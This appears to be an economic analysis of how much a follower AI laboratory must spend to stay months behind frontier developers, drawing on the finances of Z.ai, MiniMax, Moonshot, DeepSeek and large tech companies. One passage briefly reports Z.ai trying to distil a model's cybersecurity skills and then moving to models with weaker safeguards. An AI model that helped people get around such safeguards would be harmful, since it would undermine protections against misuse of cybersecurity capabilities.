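New chip controls will make even that test hard to interpret. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources in November who described both the controls and the crackdown on distillation as threats to Chinese developers. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, so a longer lag in 2027 may have little to do with Claude.

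### Inventing instead of copying

A follower cut off from the leaders' outputs could still find better methods itself, and individual discoveries can be cheap. For each of the 36 innovations, Barnett estimated the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The original Transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which would cost about $64 today at the $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP worked out earlier.

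Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have made under strict limits on chips or total operations. With eight H100 chips, which would cost about $256,000 at the price SemiAnalysis assumed for DeepSeek's servers, they could have made about half. They could also have made about half with no more operations than were used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing some of them took many chips. One method for spreading training across machines used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

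Among innovations that needed more than negligible computing, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $1.6 million at the same price, and will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

These figures cover only the successes. Suppose nineteen ideas fail for each one that works, and each trial costs $1.6 million. One innovation then costs $32 million, and the five that DeepSeek contributed to V3 would cost $160 million, about what MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on research computing in a year. The failure rate is invented, but a copier does avoid the cost of failed trials. Barnett's estimates also omit most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. They exclude post-training and everything the closed developers have kept secret, so they are least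 complete where the leaders are furthest ahead.

A follower with a budget in the low hundreds of millions could therefore make some useful discoveries every year, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done, but it could not expect to rediscover everything the leaders find with research budgets many times larger.

### What a copier needs from its leader

Imitation alone only moves a student model towards its teacher's performance. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results, a student with unlimited size and data reaches exactly the teacher's loss. Some of their students outperformed weak teachers, and reinforcement learning can improve a model further, but a follower that relies mainly on copying needs each new leading model to make its next advance.

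Distillation also requires the leader to sell access. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it thought weaker. A follower can switch like this while several leaders compete for customers, but one leader's restrictions matter much more if the others adopt them too.

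Leaders cannot shut out copiers completely without giving up revenue, because copiers train their models on the same text that customers pay for. But leaders can delay selling their best models, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 two months after Mythos Preview. A copier that learns only from public models starts two months late, and then still has to collect the answers and train on them.

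## The smallest budget that holds a place near the frontier

Falling costs and cheap learning both reduce what a follower must spend, and there are two ways to estimate by how much. The first is to calculate what share of a leader's research spending a follower needs at a given lag. The second is to add up what developers that stayed close to the frontier spent and raised. The two methods give very different answers for a short lag.

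### The follower's share

Suppose a leader now spends *B* a year on research, and its spending grows *h* times a year. *L* years ago it spent *B* ÷ *h*^*L*. A follower that wants only what that money bought pays less than the leader did, because the cost of a fixed capability has been falling *g* times a year since then. So

follower's bill = *B* ÷ (*h* × *g*)^*L*.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues' estimate for the largest final training runs gives *h* = 2.4. Estimates of *g* run from 3 to 60, and the table shows what each implies.

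| Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | Share at 3 months | Share at 6 months | Share at 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 6 | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 16 | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 60 | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |

On any of these estimates, a follower one year behind the leader needs only a small part of the leader's budget. A follower three months behind needs roughly a third to three fifths of it, which few people would call small. The argument's third premise therefore holds at a lag of a year but not at three months, unless the closer followers save money in some way the formula leaves out.

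A higher *h* makes the follower's share smaller only because the leader now spends more. The follower still pays what the leader paid *L* years ago, less the fall in costs since then. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, and with *h* = 4 and *g* = 6 the three shares fall to 45%, 20% and 4%.

### Reaching a level once and staying near

A follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader must always spend the same share of the leader's budget, so its spending grows as fast as the leader's. In the table, the leader spends $20 billion a year on research, with *h* = 2.4 and *g* = 6. The last column shows the cost of reaching only the level that a follower six months behind must match today.

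| Years from now | Leader's yearly bill | Holding a six-month lag | Reaching today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 1 | $48 billion | $13 billion | $880 million |
| 2 | $115 billion | $30 billion | $146 million |
| 3 | $276 billion | $73 billion | $24 million |

After three years, keeping the same lag behind the frontier costs about 3,000 times as much as reaching the old level. Commentators in January 2025 mostly focused on the cost of reaching a fixed level, shown in the last column. They took DeepSeek's success in reaching one level cheaply as evidence that it could stay near the frontier cheaply.

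Leaders may not be able to keep multiplying their spending by 2.4 each year for three more years. If their spending grows more slowly, the follower's costs will too, and if it stops growing, a follower can keep the same lag on a constant budget.

### What the formula assumes

The estimates of *g* measure computing, but the follower pays in money. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assumed, a *g* of 6 becomes 8.4 in money terms, and the share at six months falls from 26% to 22%. But chips do not always get cheaper. If rents rose by half over a year, the 6 would instead become 4, and the share would rise to 32%. There is no reason to expect researchers' wages to fall.

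A more serious assumption is that experiments get cheaper at the same rate as final training runs. By Denain and Wu's figures, final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Suppose a leader now spends $100 on research and spent $64.50 six months ago, of which $6.45 went on final runs and about $58 on everything else. With *g* = 6, a follower can repeat the final runs for $2.63. That is its total if it needs none of the experiments, but the total rises to almost $61 if it has to repeat them all at the original price. The true share at six months could be anywhere from 3% to 61%, and the formula's 26% amounts to a guess about how much experimenting the follower can skip.

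The follower must also know the methods that lowered costs. In the formula, the follower gains this knowledge steadily over time, so at a lag of zero it pays the same as the leader. In practice, a follower can learn a good deal within days of a release by buying the new model's outputs.

*B* is also an estimate. If two thirds of Anthropic's $18.8 billion computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 was for research, its research computing cost about $17 billion a year at the average rate for those months and $26 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. The $20 billion in the table is a round figure between the two and excludes staff costs.

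### What Z.ai and MiniMax spent

Z.ai and MiniMax are listed companies, so they have to publish their results twice a year. The figures below come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate its own conversions imply.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
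| Cost of sales | $104 million | $96 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Pay for all staff, including shares | $72 million | $69 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Cash and similar assets, end of June | $594 million | $1,323 million |
| Bank loans, end of June | $331 million | $134 million |

Cost of sales is mainly the cost of serving customers, and at Z.ai it rose chiefly because of computing fees. It made up about a quarter of each company's combined spending on serving customers and research. Customers paid more than this cost at both companies, so a follower's minimum budget can leave it out. That leaves a research budget of about $600 million a year for each company. Even if every employee worked in research, at least $245 million of Z.ai's half-year research spending and $228 million of MiniMax's went on something other than pay,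 mostly computing.

A follower that wants only a language model could spend somewhat less than MiniMax, which also makes video and audio models. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said that text models get about four times the training resources of video models, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

The accounts probably understate the cash a follower needs. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax had rented all its research computing, so its past R&D expense is a good guide to its costs. But in the first half of 2026, its property and equipment rose from under $2 million to $75 million, and its prepayments and other receivables rose from $17 million to $266 million. If most of this was for computing, MiniMax spent up to twice its reported R&D expense in cash, although it also owed suppliers $112 million more than at the start of the year.

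Z.ai's use of its listing money also supports this. *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), which the company issued under its older name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports that its January listing raised HK$4.9 billion, or about $630 million. The company had set aside 70% of that, about $440 million, for research and had used it all by the end of June. Its accounts show only $317 million of R&D, so some of the money may have gone on older bills or on computing paid for in advance.

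### How fast their budgets grew

MiniMax's R&D spending was 2.4 times its level a year earlier, which happens to match the growth rate in the formula. Z.ai's grew much more slowly, from 2.2 billion yuan in 2024 to 3.2 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*. In the first half of 2026 it was up only 34% on the year.

Yet Z.ai released six versions of its GLM model in about eleven months, and the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index rose from 32 to 60. Z.ai says it made the latest version, GLM-5.3, cheaply by keeping the architecture and size of GLM-5.2 and spending one month on more reinforcement learning on long tasks. In Z.ai's own test, GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more real programming tasks than GLM-5.2.

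Z.ai does not expect this to work indefinitely. It told shareholders that once it exhausts the gains from post-training, further growth must come from a better base model, and it is already training a larger one. It therefore plans to spend more on research. In July 2026 it sold new shares for about $4 billion and set aside 55% of that for research, to be spent by the end of 2027. This money alone provides about $1.5 billion a year, 2.4 times the pace of the first half. Two companies are a small sample, but neither offers any sign that a follower can hold its place for long on a flat budget.

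Growth of this kind quickly uses up a large reserve. *Global Offering*, the prospectus for MiniMax's listing, implies net proceeds of about HK$3.8 billion ($490 million), with the money for models and products spread over five years. In its first six months as a listed company, MiniMax spent an amount equal to three fifths of those proceeds on R&D. In July it raised roughly another $2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. Together with its cash in June, that made about $3.4 billion. The money would last almost six years if adjusted losses stayed at their first-half pace, but less than two if they grew 2.4-fold a year. MiniMax would have to repay some of it sooner, when the bonds mature in 2027, unless their holders convert them.

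Sales do not yet pay for research at Z.ai or MiniMax. Z.ai's platform took in about $133 million in August 2026, nearly as much as the whole company took in during the first half, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). At that pace and the platform's 24.6% gross margin, Z.ai would have about $390 million a year left after serving customers, but it spends more than $630 million a year on R&D. MiniMax had annualised revenue of over $800 million by August, according to Yicai. At the company's overall margin of 17.9%, that would leave about $140 million for research that costs almost $600 million. MiniMax met its cash needs mainly from financing.

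Investors' willingness to pay can also change within weeks. Z.ai sold new shares at HK$1,588 each, almost fourteen times the January share price. Huxiu reported that the shares had fallen to HK$1,195 by the end of August. At that price, the same sale would have raised a quarter less.

### What Moonshot's fundraising implies

Moonshot has stayed closer to the frontier than either company, but its accounts are not public. It applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), so outsiders have to infer its budget from the money it has raised.

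In May 2026 Moonshot secured over $2 billion from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the phone operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In July it raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. It had sought only $1 billion to $2 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Before that round closed, Moonshot was planning another for August, according to a source in Jiang's *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The next round valued the company at $50 billion, but Moonshot has not disclosed how much it sought, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*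 (2026). It hopes to raise a further $3 billion from its Hong Kong listing.

Z.ai intends to spend 55% of its money on research over about a year and a half. If Moonshot does the same, the $2 billion from May would pay for roughly $750 million of research a year, and July's money would raise that to roughly $2.1 billion. The lower figure is closer to what Kimi K3 cost, because Moonshot launched K3 before the July round closed, although it may also have had older money to spend. The higher figure may be more than Moonshot needs, since it raised so much partly because investors were eager after K3. Its annualised revenue was only $300 million in June, before K3 came out, so sales could not have paid for either budget.

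### Yearly budgets for three lags

The table compares the two methods at late 2026 prices. The first column of figures uses a leader's research bill of $20 billion and values of *g* from 60 down to 6. The second uses R&D budgets and excludes the cost of serving customers.

| Lag | From a leader's bill (inferred) | From followers' finances | Basis of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | $5.8–10 billion | $0.75–2.1 billion | Inferred from Moonshot's fundraising |
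| About 6 months | $1.7–5.3 billion | $0.6–1.5 billion | Lower end measured at Z.ai, upper end planned by Z.ai |
| About 1 year | $0.14–1.4 billion | $0.3–0.5 billion | Inferred from Z.ai's figures |

The six-month row uses Z.ai, whose models were roughly four to seven months behind on most of the available tests. MiniMax has a similar budget, but its distance from the frontier is less well documented, so its spending doesn't establish what a particular lag costs. The one-year row keeps Z.ai's payroll at about $140 million a year and reduces its computing and other non-staff costs to 26% of their level in the six-month row, following the formula with *g* = 6. That payroll alone equals the lowest figure in the first column, so a year's lag probably costs more than the estimates with the fastest-falling costs suggest.

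The figures from followers' finances hardly distinguish a three-month lag from a six-month one, partly because Moonshot's budget is so uncertain. Another reason is that the two rows can describe the same company at different times of year, since its lag grows between releases.

All these budgets are for a single year. If a follower needs $1 billion in the first year and its costs then grow 2.4-fold a year, it needs $9.2 billion over three years, about three times what a flat budget would require. An owner or state deciding whether it can afford to stay near the frontier has to plan for that total.

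The second column also reflects Chinese wages. Z.ai's 981 employees each cost about $150,000 a year on average, including shares. A developer that had to pay the same number of people $500,000 each would need about $350 million more a year, which is over half of Z.ai's research budget.

### Why the two estimates disagree

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic probably spent about $6 billion on research computing, and Z.ai's non-staff research spending was about 4% of that. For a developer with 4% of the leader's bill, the formula predicts a lag of 14 months if *g* = 6 and almost eight months if *g* = 60. A six-month lag would require costs to fall about 240-fold a year, more than the 200-fold at the top of MIRI's range.

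Some of the gap probably comes from overstated progress by followers. Z.ai reported a better score than Fable 5 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, but Barry estimated for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity as a whole. If Z.ai's true lag on the work customers care about were ten months, the first method would give a budget of $0.3 billion to $2.2 billion, and Z.ai's actual budget would fall well within that range.

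The leader also spends money on things a follower does not have to match, such as failed experiments and models the leader has not yet released.

Copying is the other likely explanation. The formula can allow for it by multiplying the follower's bill by a factor, *c*, that reflects what the follower learns immediately rather than by waiting. With *g* = 6 and a lag of six months, Z.ai's spending implies that *c* is about one sixth. That is a large discount, but copying is cheap. Even Alibaba's exchanges with Claude probably cost less than $100 million.

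The value of *c* includes the errors in all the other numbers, so it does not measure the value of distillation alone, but it does put a rough limit on what followers could lose if leaders stopped it. Without the discount, and with its budget unchanged relative to the leader's, Z.ai would slip from six months behind to about 14. To stay six months behind, it would have to spend roughly six times as much on computing, or about $3 billion a year, which is within the range the first method gives for that lag.

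## Individuals and owner-funded laboratories

Many rich people could pay a first-year budget of $0.3 billion to $2 billion, at least on paper. It is harder to judge whether they could keep paying it, partly because people use "self-funded" loosely. DeepSeek, the usual example of a self-funded laboratory, sold shares to outsiders twice in 2026.

### A test of self-funding

Knowing where a developer's money came from in the past does not show whether it could cope with a capital squeeze. A stricter test is to suppose that no investor or lender supplies new money from tomorrow, and to ask whether the developer could keep its lag for two years. Two years covers several releases, so nobody can pass by living off a model they have already paid for. If the cost of holding a lag grows 2.4-fold a year, as in the last section, the developer needs

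cash on hand + two years' income ≥ first-year budget × (1 + 2.4).

Cash from earlier share sales counts as a developer's own resources here because it helps the developer get through periods when money is tight, even though it came from investors. MiniMax, for example, might barely meet the minimum with the money it has raised, but would fall short on its earnings alone.

Most large fortunes consist of shares in one or two companies, so rich owners are often less secure than they look. An owner who sells many shares at once pushes down the price, owes tax and loses some control. Borrowing against the shares does not count, because the test excludes new loans. In 2022 Elon Musk sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares, largely to buy Twitter. This was less than a tenth of his fortune at the start of the year. Tesla's share price fell by about two thirds over the year, partly because of his sales.

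An owner can also lose the fortune that funds a laboratory. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Later that year his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and much of his spending turned out to have come from customers' deposits. Anthropic already had the money, but a laboratory that relied on him for the next year's budget would have needed another funder to survive.

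An owner must also be willing to keep paying. Some owners do pay such sums for years. Jeff Bezos said in 2017 that he sold about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund his rocket company, Blue Origin. But a laboratory that depends on one person can lose its whole budget if that person loses interest.

### What High-Flyer's money bought

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 chips two years before DeepSeek became a separate company in July 2023. DeepSeek took no outside equity for almost three years after that, and High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research, chips and wages out of operating income, according to 野马财经's *腾讯京东们掏500亿“出钱不出声”，DeepSeek离赚钱还有多远？* (2026).

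High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) and returned 56.55% in 2025, according to *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (慢放, 2026). Most of the money in a hedge fund belongs to its clients, so High-Flyer's profit is the more useful figure. *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (虎嗅, 2026) puts it at about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year. Hedge funds usually earn much of their income as a share of clients' gains, so a year without gains would have cut that profit sharply.

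At a meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang described what the money had bought. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that institutions that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. According to the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Liang thought the company was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power.

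This agrees well with the formula for a follower's share. If leaders' spending grows 2.4-fold and costs fall sixfold each year, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's resources should be about 13 months behind. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is shorter, at eight months, so DeepSeek either saved resources by copying or scored better on CAISI's tests than Liang thought it deserved.

Renting 20,000 such chips at $2 an hour would cost $350 million a year. If that bill grew 2.4-fold in the second year, the two years would cost $1.19 billion, against $1.48 billion of profit from High-Flyer. The remaining $290 million could pay DeepSeek's roughly 300 employees well, though not as much as its competitors had begun to offer. So DeepSeek passes the test for a lag of about a year on High-Flyer's income alone. By the third year it would need some of Liang's savings, and by the fourth the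 20 billion yuan he put in that June would not be enough.

### The two rounds of 2026

In April 2026 the press reported that DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million from outside investors, at a valuation above $10 billion. Within days, talks with Tencent and Alibaba had pushed the valuation past $20 billion, and it was near $50 billion when the round closed in June (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*).

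DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, or roughly $7.4 billion. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) lists the reported contributions. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms IDG and Monolith each put in about 3 billion, and two other firms and a national AI fund contributed smaller sums. Outsiders supplied about 31 billion yuan, or $4.6 billion, of the total.

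The investors in DeepSeek's first external funding round got unusually little for their money. Except for the national fund, which bought its shares directly, they paid into partnerships that Liang manages, received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元首轮外部融资，估值突破500亿美元* (2026). Before the round, Liang had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Counting indirect holdings, he had about 84% of the economic benefit and all the votes, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*. That stake was worth about $50 billion at the 400 billion yuan valuation given in Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Liang could use it to buy chips only if someone outside the company bought some of the shares.

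By July DeepSeek was seeking more money. Liang then suspended the second round, partly because leaks from the May meeting had frustrated him, according to people cited by Fortune (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that talks resumed and the company completed a $15 billion round in October, nearly double its target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the round nearer $16 billion and says the investors included powerful state-backed institutions. Together, the two rounds raised more than 150 billion yuan, about $22 billion, in half a year. *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026) reports that DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September and planned to file for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

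### Whether DeepSeek needed the money

The simplest explanation is that self-funding was no longer enough. 林 reports that DeepSeek wanted the second round to pay for computing, model development, hiring and staff retention. China Money Network (2026) adds that DeepSeek planned about 1 gigawatt of extra computing capacity to support larger models. Nvidia's chief executive estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Even at a third of that price, High-Flyer would need more than twenty years of profits to pay for that capacity.

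At the May meeting Liang blamed every gap with the United States on computing power. He said the largest models were about ten times the size of China's, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan. Training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each cost $60,000 with its share of the server, the total would be $3 billion, less than half the round. Liang was probably also counting the cost of research and of running such a model, or expected to pay far more for chips that the United States does not let China buy.

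Some evidence suggests instead that DeepSeek took more money than it needed because investors offered such good terms. Its first round was about 25 times as large as the sum reported in April. DeepSeek also denied its investors votes and paused the round because its founder was annoyed, which a company short of cash can rarely do. 虎嗅 argued in its account of the June deal that investors accepted the terms because they felt they could not miss it. However, 刘 spoke to an investor who admired DeepSeek's technology but declined to invest because the company disclosed too little about its business and how investors would get their money back.

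Liang's remarks conflict on whether DeepSeek was short of capital. In The Lowdown's translation, he said that DeepSeek could not afford the high-quality labelled data American developers buy, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Asked later whether the new money would speed this up, he answered that existing capital already allowed the fastest possible expansion. He was speaking to people about to invest, so he had reasons both to show a need for their money and to seem not to depend on it. He also thought that DeepSeek was close to a net profit and could survive by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

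DeepSeek probably raised its first round more to keep staff than to buy chips. From late 2025, competitors were offering its leading researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over 100 million ($15 million), according to 虎嗅's profile of Liang. DeepSeek had no established share option scheme with which to compete. Selling even a small stake to outsiders would set a price for such options, which would explain why DeepSeek first sought only $300 million. Liang said a stable team was the one interest he could not compromise on, and 刘 reports that the risk of losing it fell considerably once employees received options.

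The second round is harder to explain without a real need for capital. DeepSeek kept its valuation at about 500 billion yuan although demand had doubled the size of the round, and 孔 infers that Liang cared more about who the shareholders were than about the valuation. But no hedge fund of High-Flyer's size could pay for a gigawatt of computing. By the formula's estimate, moving from 13 months behind the leaders to six would take about five times as much computing, and more if the leaders' budgets grow. High-Flyer could have kept DeepSeek about a year behind for two or three years, provided its researchers stayed, but Liang wanted to be closer.

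Having enough money does not guarantee a supply of chips either. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, citing the same transcript, reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

### Musk, Bezos and other people's money

Musk has backed two AI developers, including OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he gave it less than $45 million in its early years as a charity, while other donors gave more than $90 million. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI published in 2024, he warned that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was then one of the richest people in the world but did not offer to pay that himself.

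Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company announced share sales of $6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026, and raised another $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it debt. About $4 billion of the $42 billion came from SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk runs but which have many other shareholders. xAI did not announce how much of his own money he put in. It reached the frontier, since its Grok 4 model led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index when it came out in July 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now bears its costs.

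The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Jeff Bezos had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a new company with $6.2 billion in funding, partly his own. The company works on AI for engineering and manufacturing, so its progress cannot be measured by how many days it lags behind a general language model.

| Backer and developer | Backer's own money | Other people's money | Level reached |
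|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, DeepSeek until May 2026 | High-Flyer's profits, total undisclosed | None | 130 days behind with R1, about eight months with V4 Pro |
| Liang, DeepSeek from June to October 2026 | $3 billion | About $19 billion, if Liang added nothing in October | Too early to tell |
| Musk, OpenAI in its early years | Under $45 million | Over $90 million | Not yet a leader in language models |
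| Musk, xAI until January 2026 | Undisclosed | Probably most of $42 billion | Briefly led in July 2025 |
| Bezos, Project Prometheus | Undisclosed part of $6.2 billion | The rest | Not comparable |

Only DeepSeek came near the frontier on its owner's money alone, and it did so when getting there cost much less. Musk could have paid for much more of xAI than he seems to have, but investors were willing to share the risk, and he would have had to sell a great many Tesla or SpaceX shares to replace their money. While outside capital is plentiful, even the richest owners have little reason to pay for everything themselves, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if it ran out.

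### How many fortunes are large enough

Suppose an owner can spend a tenth of a fortune on AI within two years without borrowing, which is a little more than Musk raised from Tesla shares in 2022. The owner then needs a fortune ten times the two-year bill. Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in its 2025 list, 15 of them with more than $100 billion. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, and a curve through those two counts gives

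number of fortunes above *x* billion dollars ≈ 3,028 × *x*^(−1.15).

The table applies this to the budgets inferred from followers' finances.

| Lag | First-year budget | Two-year bill | Fortune needed | Fortunes that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | $0.3–0.5 billion | $1.0–1.7 billion | $10–17 billion | 115–210 |
| About 6 months | $0.6–1.5 billion | $2.0–5.1 billion | $20–51 billion | 30–95 |
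| About 3 months | $0.75–2.1 billion | $2.6–7.1 billion | $26–71 billion | 20–70 |

Fortunes have mostly grown since the 2025 list, so the counts may be too low. They may also be too high, because the budgets assume Chinese wages and cheap copying. Without the saving from copying, staying three months behind the frontier costs $5.8 billion to $10 billion in the first year, which requires a fortune of $200 billion to $340 billion. Only three people on the list had more than $200 billion.

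If a crash halved every fortune, the number of people above any given level of wealth would fall by about 55%, and those who dropped out would include many whose wealth is in technology shares. Liang's fortune is now mostly in such shares.

The fourth premise therefore holds for individuals for about two years, but a longer commitment quickly becomes expensive. If an owner has *S* to spend and the first year costs *b*, the money lasts

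years = ln(1 + 1.4 × *S* ÷ *b*) ÷ ln 2.4.

| Fortune, with a tenth of it to spend | 1 year behind ($0.4 billion at first) | 6 months behind ($1 billion) | 3 months behind ($1.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| $100 billion | 4.1 years | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |
| $300 billion | 5.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

Even if an owner could turn a $100 billion fortune entirely into cash, the money would keep a laboratory six months behind the leaders for less than six years, because each tenfold increase in money adds only about two and a half years. If the leaders stopped increasing their budgets, $10 billion would last ten years.

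## Companies with large earnings

Unlike a fortune, which runs down as it is spent, a profitable company earns a new budget every year. The test of self-funding is still whether it could keep its place for two years without new money from investors or lenders. A leader that spends $20 billion on research in the first year and 2.4 times as much in the second needs $68 billion. At the same growth rate, a follower that starts at $1 billion needs $3.4 billion. The $20 billion is close to Anthropic's annual rate of spending, since its research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World.

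### What the largest spenders have left

Operating cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in after it has paid wages, suppliers and taxes. Capital spending is the money it spends on buildings, chips and other assets that last for years. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Cut in capital spending that would close the gap |
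|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 18% |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 6% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | 20% |

Alphabet, which owns Google, had negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, attributes part of the shortfall to timing, because unpaid customer bills, tax payments, a growing stock of unsold goods and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Alphabet more than covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. It plans to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of the year, so the gap will more than double unless its cash flow recovers.

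*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports the capital spending and free cash flow from which Meta's operating cash flow in the table is calculated. Amazon (2026) reports its own operating cash flow and free cash flow, and the difference between them is its capital spending, net of sales and incentives. The company attributes the outflow mainly to investment in AI. Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, according to 华尔街见闻. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon could fund its capital spending, which he expects to grow significantly in 2027.

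Microsoft is the exception. Its free cash flow shrank but stayed positive, according to Eastmoney's *AI商业化兑现* (2026), and it made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the quarter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that the financial divide among the biggest spenders is widening as rising costs push some of Microsoft's rivals towards capital markets.

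### Their own models and their customers' data centres

By free cash flow alone, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all depend on outside capital or savings. But most of Amazon's capital spending, and a large part of Alphabet's, goes on data centres whose computing power they rent to other companies. Neither company publishes a separate budget for its own models, so the split has to be estimated.

Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Cloud rents out chips and sells Google's Gemini models to businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with older uses such as recommending videos. If capital spending divides the same way, $25.7 billion of the quarter's $51.4 billion was for Cloud, and operating cash flow would have covered the rest with $16.6 billion to spare.

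That calculation still counts recommendation systems as part of the AI programme, and it relies on Cloud's income. Even without Cloud, Google could pay for a programme several times the size of Anthropic's from advertising and subscriptions. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter. Anthropic spent an average of under $5 billion a quarter on research and development in the first half of the year.

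No one can trace Alphabet's bond money to particular chips, but if Alphabet could no longer sell bonds, it could keep its research and build less for customers. Amazon could do the same. Its cloud business, AWS, made $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion quarterly operating profit, but its shops and other businesses made the other $10.3 billion, about twice Anthropic's quarterly research spending. Microsoft could find as much without touching its investments, because it paid shareholders $10.2 billion in dividends and share purchases that quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1*.

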